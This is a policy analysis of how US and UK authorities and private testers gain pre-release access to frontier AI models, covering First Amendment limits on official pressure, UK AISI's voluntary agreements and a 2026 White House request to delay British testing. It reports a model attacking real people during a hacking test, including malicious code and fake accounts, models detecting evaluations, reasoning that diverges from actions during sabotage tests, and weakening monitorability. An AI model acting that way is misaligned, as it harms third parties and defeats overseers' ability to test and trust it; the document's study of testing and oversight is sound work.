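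In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the conduct of Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, who allegedly told insurers that she would go easier on their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the gun lobby. The justices held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade as forcefully as they like, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts usually consider four factors when deciding whether a request was really a threat, but they look at the whole context and don't require all four.

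| Factor | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Kessler's July 2026 warning about companies that avoid review | Reported request to pause cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Request not published | Blunt, and in public testimony | Request not published, and the NSA disputes the reports |
| Power over the company | The White House directs the department that had just restricted Anthropic | Kessler's bureau imposes export controls | The NSA has no known power to license models, but it decides which ones are covered |
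| Whether the company felt threatened | OpenAI complied but objected to the practice | Kessler said the industry had got the message | The companies described close consultation |
| Mention of consequences | None reported | "Tools" to limit a model's distribution | None reported |

Kessler's warning looks most like coercion on these factors. A developer that sued over it would still have to show that its speech was at stake, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and refusing to let an engineer test a product isn't obviously speech. The government would say it cared whether the model was dangerous, not what opinions the model expressed. Officials often threaten companies with lawful penalties to get safety information, and courts rarely see a First Amendment problem in that.

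The developer's best reply would be that officials were really controlling publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue that they deserve similar protection, but weights are much harder for people to read than source code, and courts haven't settled the question. The argument would be weaker for a company that sells access to a hosted model and strongest for the cryptographers, since a mathematical paper is plainly speech. If officials threatened a researcher into withholding a paper, the researcher would have a much better case than a company that turned down CAISI, though the government would have a strong security interest.

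A company's criticism of a testing programme is certainly speech, so if officials retaliate by cutting its contracts or restricting its exports, the company doesn't have to show that the model itself is speech. Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin on roughly that basis. A company that refuses a test publicly therefore has a better legal claim than one that refuses quietly, which has little speech to defend, but a public refusal also brings it into open conflict with the government.

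The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may better protect a developer that quietly refuses testing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must be able to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before they are penalised for refusing to show police their guest records. A developer could demand the same if officials tried to penalise it directly for keeping testers out. But the case wouldn't obviously help if Commerce cited national security to restrict the model's export and never mentioned the refusal.

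Winning in court may not bring much relief either. When the *Vullo* case went back to the lower courts, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time. A court can also order officials to stop, but a phone call leaves much less to challenge than Lutnick's letter did. Customers have an even harder time. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed to show that official pressure had caused platforms to remove their posts. After that ruling, a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had to prove that the White House, rather than OpenAI's own caution, had caused the delay.

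## How the UK AI Security Institute gets access and tests models

British officials have far less leverage over AI companies than US officials do, because most leading developers are American and no British minister can threaten anything comparable to the export control order of June 2026. Developers still let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their models before release. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

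### What AISI is

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. When the government changed the institute's name in February 2025, it also announced a deal with Anthropic on public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

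Under both names, AISI has depended on companies' consent to test their models. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. The government chose this voluntary approach. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary at the time of the Bletchley summit, told MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" there and that no AI bill was coming that session, according to a UK Parliament hearing transcript. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Under that approach, a financial regulator deals with AI in banks and a medical regulator with AI in hospitals,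 but nobody is responsible for approving the underlying general-purpose model.

In January 2026 the government had to say what it could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might seriously help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, and to unnamed laws on chemical and biological incidents. The unnamed laws presumably apply to people who handle dangerous materials, not to the company whose model helped them. Narayan named no power to stop the release, and there probably isn't one.

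### What the companies have signed

DSIT has published memoranda of understanding with three developers. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to continue Anthropic's existing research with AISI on capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser, since the collaboration "may include" a wider partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind promised the most, agreeing in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models".

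| Developer | Published | Promise of access to models | Duration | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | None | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | None | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | 36 months | No |

Even Google DeepMind's promise leaves out most of the details a tester would want. The memorandum sets no minimum period for access before release and doesn't mention versions without safeguards. The company could arguably keep its promise by giving AISI an ordinary account an hour before other customers got theirs. Presumably neither side intended that, but AISI couldn't use the memorandum to insist on more.

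The memoranda probably aren't the reason AISI gets models. It tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before any of them existed. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts both refer to an existing partnership with AISI, and DSIT doesn't appear to have published the partnership's terms. There may be other documents. AISI's website mentions a "new research MOU" with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

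Most of the text in the three memoranda is about business. Google DeepMind and DSIT planned to explore a version of Gemini for government departments, and OpenAI discussed taking part in the government's "AI Growth Zones" for data centres. DSIT, AISI's parent department, is therefore also a possible customer of the companies AISI tests, and wants them to invest in Britain. DSIT tried to separate these roles by saying that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competing for contracts. The clause should reassure a company that is thinking of leaving, but DSIT may also be under pressure, because a department that hopes for a new data centre has a reason not to quarrel with the company over access to a model.

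### From access to report

Officials and Anthropic have disclosed an unusual amount about AISI's work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models that the US Commerce Department restricted in June 2026. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords a week after the models' release on 9 June that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release. Neither AISI nor Anthropic seems to have disclosed the date this access began.

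Ministers don't usually confirm whether AISI has had access to a model. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the minister who replied, said the government doesn't give "a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities.

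AISI runs some tests with a model's safeguards on and others with them off. It had only a short time to attack Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic says AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

AISI doesn't appear to publish how long its test periods last, which makes it hard to interpret a test that finds no problems. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours with a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

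Suppose testers need ten hours on average to find a bypass and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. In a 40-hour test, they will find it about 98% of the time. If the next model takes 40 times as long to break, they will find a bypass in the same 40 hours only about 10% of the time. The improved safeguards will slow attackers too, but attackers, unlike testers, don't have to finish before launch. Test periods therefore need to get longer as safeguards improve, or testers will miss more of the remaining flaws.

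AISI gives the developer its findings early enough to act on them. The findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the developer decides which changes to make. In the Lords debate, one peer claimed that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of both models before launch, including weaknesses that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released "the model" regardless. The minister didn't confirm or deny this. If the peer was right, AISI found the weaknesses in time but had no say over the release. The peer's account is harsher than Anthropic's, but both could be true, because a jailbreak can be too narrow to count as universal and still extract something dangerous.

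Early access is useful even if the developer changes nothing, because the government can use the findings in the meantime. The minister told the Lords that officials had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies and regulators about the new models.

AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it mainly shared its results inside government and with the companies. It now publishes more, but it has to consider the sensitivities Narayan mentioned. The most detailed public account of Mythos 5 testing came after a test went wrong.

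### The Mythos 5 incident

AISI gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers left the model connected to the internet, as was standard for them at the time, and its safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

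In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people will later install. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI identified the incident in July and found that it had caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). It published an incident report on 4 August, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behaviour.

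The nine runs, 21% of the total, don't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers in ordinary use, because customers rarely ask a model with its safeguards off to hack something. But they revealed a disposition that a test of knowledge or skill would have missed. They also gave developers a new reason to ask how AISI contains the models they share with it. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and improved how it isolates and monitors models.

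### What the hacking tests have found

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, AISI published results from testing a newer version on two simulated networks, known as "cyber ranges". Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

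Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For a security official, the first success may matter most, since an attacker can also try ten times. A single test before launch also goes out of date. Here, the newer version outperformed the earlier ones, so anyone relying on AISI's first results would have underestimated the model within weeks.

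AISI also compares closed models with open-weight ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly how long British defenders have between a closed model gaining an ability and anyone being able to download an open-weight model with the same ability. Access to the closed model before its release gives them a little more time, which matters more as the gap shrinks.

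### When the model suspects a test

A model can't complete a cyber range by accident, so a success is good evidence of ability whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. Tests of behaviour are less reliable because they measure what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave, and it may act differently if it detects the test.

To test whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI researchers built a tool that simulates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. They based it on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and AISI reported that models considered much less often that they might be in a test when the new version was used. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed models records of simulated work alongside records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked which were which. Four models,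 including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, did little better than guessing.

In a later round that included Mythos Preview, however, every model could reliably tell UK AISI's tests from real use when asked, which AISI called an important limitation of its work. In the same round, the researchers gave models a history of work that already contained reasoning about sabotage, to see whether they would continue. When Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning didn't match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why. For example, Mythos Preview sometimes thought about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless.

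On 2 December 2026 AISI published a broader warning, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make monitoring possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

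In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

A clean result could be almost worthless if the model considers, in 96% of runs, that it might be in a test. Suppose AISI runs 100 tests at that rate and the model behaves well in all of them. If it behaves well because of that thought, only the other four runs show how it acts without it. A model that misbehaved in one in ten runs without that thought would still get through all four cleanly about 66% of the time. If all 100 runs had been informative, it would have got through them cleanly only about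 once in 38,000 tries.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and behave the same way anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This may partly work, but testers can't tell from a clean result whether it has.

Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and they count a transcript only if the model's awareness of a test seems to have shaped a substantive choice. By that stricter standard, the figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Though lower than the figure for awareness alone, it may be more worrying because it concerns what the model did. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,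 or in which direction.

In the Mythos 5 incident, suspecting a test seems to have made the model behave worse, whereas most people worry that suspicion will make a model behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

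Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that has misjudged whether a situation was real could do so again and behave badly in actual use. A bad result in a behavioural test is then a good reason to delay a release, while a good result is only a weak reason to go ahead.

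The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that more of the effort should go into releasing models in stages, watching how they behave in use and responding to incidents. For AISI, that would mean keeping access after launch, because tests lack the realism of actual use. Developers might find this harder to grant than access for a few weeks of testing, since it would involve customers' data.

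### What AISI has gone without

The clearest case of AISI not getting access to a model is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in September 2026 without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's announcement said only that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. *Politico* linked the decision to a White House request that American officials test new models first, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic declined to comment to *Politico*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute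 lacked access.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have suggested that the July incident played a part, though AISI had published its report on the incident only weeks before. Anthropic then worked on its own investigation in parallel with AISI's. It also gave AISI the next model, Mythos 5.2, before release.

More often AISI gets a model but not everything it would like to see. In the sabotage tests, its researchers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. This is a serious gap, because AISI found the mismatch between Mythos Preview's reasoning and its actions only by comparing the two. A model may look better simply because its developer shows testers less of its reasoning. Developers have commercial reasons to protect a model's full reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models, but those reasons are weaker when the reader is a government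 institute that can keep it confidential.

Testers have also repeatedly been short of time, from the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose findings they called preliminary, to the test of Fable 5 in 2026. Outsiders can't tell how common any of these gaps are. Ministers won't list the models AISI has received, so the public can't tell whether a company with no published AISI results has refused access, was never asked for it, or has cooperated in private.

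### What a company would lose by refusing

AISI asks developers for access to their models. The law does not penalise a refusal, and AISI cannot delay a release. Written agreements vary by developer. Google DeepMind has a published memorandum with a clause on access, so tests of its models are formal and voluntary. Tests of other developers' models may be ad hoc, or formal under terms that DSIT hasn't published.

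A company that refused AISI access would lose a good security test. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and its links with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists give it expertise that few private testers can match. The company would also be unable to tell customers at launch that AISI had examined the model. A large developer could survive these losses, especially if it can get a similar test from CAISI.

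Companies also face some informal pressure. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), so companies have a reason to keep that system looking adequate. A well-publicised refusal would help the peers who already want AISI to have a veto. Losing government contracts is a more remote threat, because DSIT has disclaimed any link with procurement, at least in its memorandum with Google DeepMind, and there is no sign that it has ever punished a company for withholding a model.

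The Mythos 5.1 case supports this view. Anthropic left AISI out, and no British official is reported to have fined it, cancelled a contract or restricted its products. The case is an imperfect test because Anthropic seems to have been following the wishes of the US government, which British ministers may have blamed more than the company. They might respond more harshly to a developer that refused AISI purely for its own convenience, but that developer would still be free to launch in Britain the same day.

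## The US request to hold new models back from UK testers

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan wrote that *Politico* reported the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. By then Anthropic had released one model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. The White House reportedly reversed itself in October.

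### Joint testing before the request

On 1 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and her British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding for their AI safety institutes to work together on testing. The institutes would develop common test methods, share information about models' abilities and risks, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model.

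The two institutes soon went further and jointly tested two unreleased American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Neither institute had to wait for the other to finish. But the memorandum was an agreement between governments, so it gave neither institute a right of access to any company's model.

The institutes kept working together after the US administration changed. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, though testing a Chinese model didn't require the US government to share anything American.

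### How Anthropic released Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September alongside Fable 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, went only to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with American officials to bring in more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible".

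The *Financial Times* reported about a week later that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, while comparable American organisations had. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and said AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September and classed its hacking ability as "critical".

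AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 from 1 September like any other customer, but it lacked both access before launch and a version with fewer safeguards. Not having that version probably matters more when testing hacking ability.

The public also lost findings like those AISI had contributed to the system card for Mythos 5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The summary of Anthropic's next card, *System Card* (2026), cites outside testing by METR, a private research group, on whether the model could speed up AI research. It also raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.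 The new model would have been a good one for AISI to examine.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. *Politico* wrote that the company appeared to have agreed to the White House's request. That is a reasonable guess, but the dates make it less certain.

Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September, so any pre-release test would have taken place in August or earlier. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House gave its instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, which is hard to reconcile with the launch date. No published account gives the date of the request. If ONCD made it in August, that could explain Anthropic's decision, but not why OpenAI shared Astra. Perhaps American testers finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, or perhaps ONCD approached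 the two companies on different dates.

Another possibility is that the restrictions on Mythos 5 carried over to Mythos 5.1. When the export controls ended in June, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about foreign ones. A general rule about foreign organisations may therefore have excluded AISI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in a similar position. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. A general rule would also explain why OpenAI behaved differently, since Astra was for general release. But this explanation is an inference, and it doesn't rule out a specific request about AISI as well.

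A third possible reason for the withholding is AISI's accident in July, when models it was testing attacked real targets on the internet. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore had more reason than OpenAI to worry about how AISI contained its models. But no published account links the accident to the withholding, and OpenAI shared its next major model with AISI even though GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved.

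Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1, so the second occasion may be the company's reported agreement to the US request.

### The White House's reasons

A senior administration official told *Politico* that the US wanted to review new models first. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

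The security argument has some merit. Each additional organisation with access to a powerful hacking model increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it, and the July incident showed that AISI's containment wasn't perfect. But British and American companies run much of the same software, so if AISI finds that a model can exploit a flaw in a common browser, patching the flaw protects both countries. AISI also has a much bigger budget than CAISI, so making AISI wait may leave American systems less secure.

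The claim about existing policy is harder to assess because it could mean either that American officials test first or that AISI gets no access before release. Known cases of AISI getting access before release rule out the second meaning.

| Model | Release | AISI tested it before release? | US government tested it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes, jointly | Yes, jointly |
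| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes, jointly | Yes, jointly |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | Reportedly |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Probably |

A policy of American testing first could fit the 2026 cases if the American tests started or finished before the British ones, but it doesn't fit the joint tests of 2024. The official may have been describing a practice that began with the model-review framework that companies accepted in August 2026, but no published document confirms this.

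Even a rule that only sets the order of testing can leave AISI with no time to test. Suppose a developer has a testable version 35 days before launch. If both governments test at once, each can have all 35 days. If the US goes first and takes the 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI gets five. If the version is ready only 25 days before launch and the US uses them all, AISI gets none. The framework's reported preference for nearly finished models makes the last case more likely.

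### What stood behind the request

No account of the request mentions an order, a licence condition or a clause in an agreement. ONCD has no known power to license models or fine their developers. No one appears to have published the wording of the request, so it is unclear whether it was made in writing.

Three unpublished texts might restrict sharing with foreign governments: the framework, CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the detailed terms of Anthropic's June promise to work with the government on standards for future releases. If that promise covered foreign testers, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, would have had a written reason to agree to the request. But this is speculation, and an official defending the request would probably have mentioned a signed commitment if there had been one.

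Anthropic broke no known promise to the UK government, since their memorandum contains none about access to models. The request would have been more awkward for Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has promised AISI "priority technical access". *Politico* reported that the request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, and named no other companies. But according to Butcher's summary, the *Telegraph* listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again. Perhaps ONCD had approached Google DeepMind too, or the *Telegraph* was describing a general change of policy.

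### Whether a company could have refused

As far as outsiders can tell, refusing the request would have been lawful. It is less clear whether June's export controls had made refusal unrealistic.

Export controls fit the September request better than they fit the June dispute. That dispute began with a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, whereas in September the White House was concerned about a transfer to a foreign government, which is much closer to the purpose of export law. A company that refused ONCD could easily imagine Commerce sending a letter that named AISI. Commerce would still have had to show that testing a hosted model counts as an export, but Anthropic knew from experience how quickly such a letter takes effect.

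Other signs suggested that officials expected a say over who got new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC's sources said in July that companies needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House denied this. An official told Quartz (2026) that all engagement with the labs was voluntary and that decisions on "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Two months later, ONCD asked two of those companies to change the timing and scope of their sharing with the UK.

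But none of the accounts reports a threat. Kessler's warning to Congress in July was about companies that avoid American review, and a company that sends its model to both CAISI and AISI is not avoiding it. Fear of export controls also does not fully explain how these companies behave. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government anyway.

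Agreeing also exposed Anthropic to little more than some bad press and a missed security test. If it had refused, it might have lost another product, and a company might agree to avoid that even if it thought the loss unlikely. Refusal was probably unrealistic for Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether this was also true of OpenAI, which declined to comment and has not said whether it held back any model because of the request.

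The request is best described as informal pressure. Officials normally use such pressure to get a model tested, but here they used it to delay an ally's test.

### The reaction in Britain

The *Financial Times* reported that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist and that reviews of frontier AI would become, in the words of Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), "the sole province of Washington". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Some officials may well think this way, but it is an odd view of AISI, which has no power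 to govern.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A British law would have helped less than Newton-Rex suggests. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. The law could have covered Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. If Washington still objected to sharing it, Anthropic would have had to choose between disappointing the White House and leaving the British market, at least for a while.

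### Access since October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters.

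Butcher called the policy a ban and wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Reuters wrote that it had "requested" this. "Requested" is the safer word, since *Politico* used it first, a British official confirmed that report, and nobody has produced an order. The reversal is also informal. The reports don't specify whether AISI may now test alongside American officials or must still wait for them to finish.

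AISI did get Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, before release. Neither side appears to have published the date or the terms. Anthropic had released the model by 11 November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. AISI may therefore have received it in the month after the reversal, or possibly earlier. Anthropic also seems to have relaxed its rules for customers. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the model to "vetted organizations" without limiting it to American ones.

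By December, AISI was again testing at least some of the most powerful American models before their release. The Next Web had suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception, and so far it appears to have been. But AISI regained its access because a minister persuaded the White House to change its mind, and no published agreement prevents ONCD from making the same request before the next launch.

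## Tests by outside firms and at a company's own initiative

AISI did not test Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's system card for the model cited a test by the private group METR. Developers arrange many tests like this without government involvement. They invite specialists, hire security firms and let selected customers try a model early. Because these tests are voluntary, the developer has a lot of control over the terms.

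### Who tests, and on whose terms

METR is a Californian non-profit that measures how much work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for signs that a model would deceive people or secretly pursue its own goals. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests hacking ability, and SecureBio, a non-profit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Early customers, who are less specialised, try the model on their own work and report what goes wrong. This can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, but early customers rarely look for catastrophic risks.

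Whether developers pay for a test depends on the tester. METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Irregular is a business that sells to AI developers. Companies rarely disclose the price of a test, so outsiders often can't tell whether a tester worked for a fee or as a research partner.

By choosing the tester, the developer also largely chooses what is tested. The tester usually designs the test, but the developer's decisions about access limit what the tester can learn, as they do for AISI. Testers also normally sign confidentiality agreements, which may let the developer review a report or keep parts of it secret.

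Testers can at least decline to give a verdict. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, less than two weeks before the model's launch. Apollo saw no blatant misbehaviour, but it often found remarks in the model's output that this might be a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without designing new experiments, which would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

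### METR's test of GPT-5

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is still a useful example because METR described the terms of its access as well as the results, though the report is more than a year old and current models are far more capable.

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside OpenAI's control, or by sabotaging its developers' work. Its main measurement was the model's "time horizon". METR timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, which took them anywhere from seconds to many hours, and then gave the same tasks to the model. It assumes that the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

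σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses to rank models and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

For GPT-5, METR estimated *h* at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 4.5 hours. METR's conclusion didn't depend on the exact figure. It judged that a model at this level was very unlikely to cause any of the three catastrophes, because each would probably require the model to work successfully on its own for much longer.

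METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before release and could read its reasoning, which helped because GPT-5 sometimes wrote there that it was probably being tested. OpenAI also answered a list of questions, including whether it had trained the model in ways that would make its reasoning misleading, but METR couldn't check the answers from outside. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this condition, but readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a more alarming report.

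Four weeks of testing may now be a lot to ask for. R&D World (2026) cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Four weeks is more than half of that gap.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. It had roughly 50 partners in its first month, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. No government appears to have asked for the programme.

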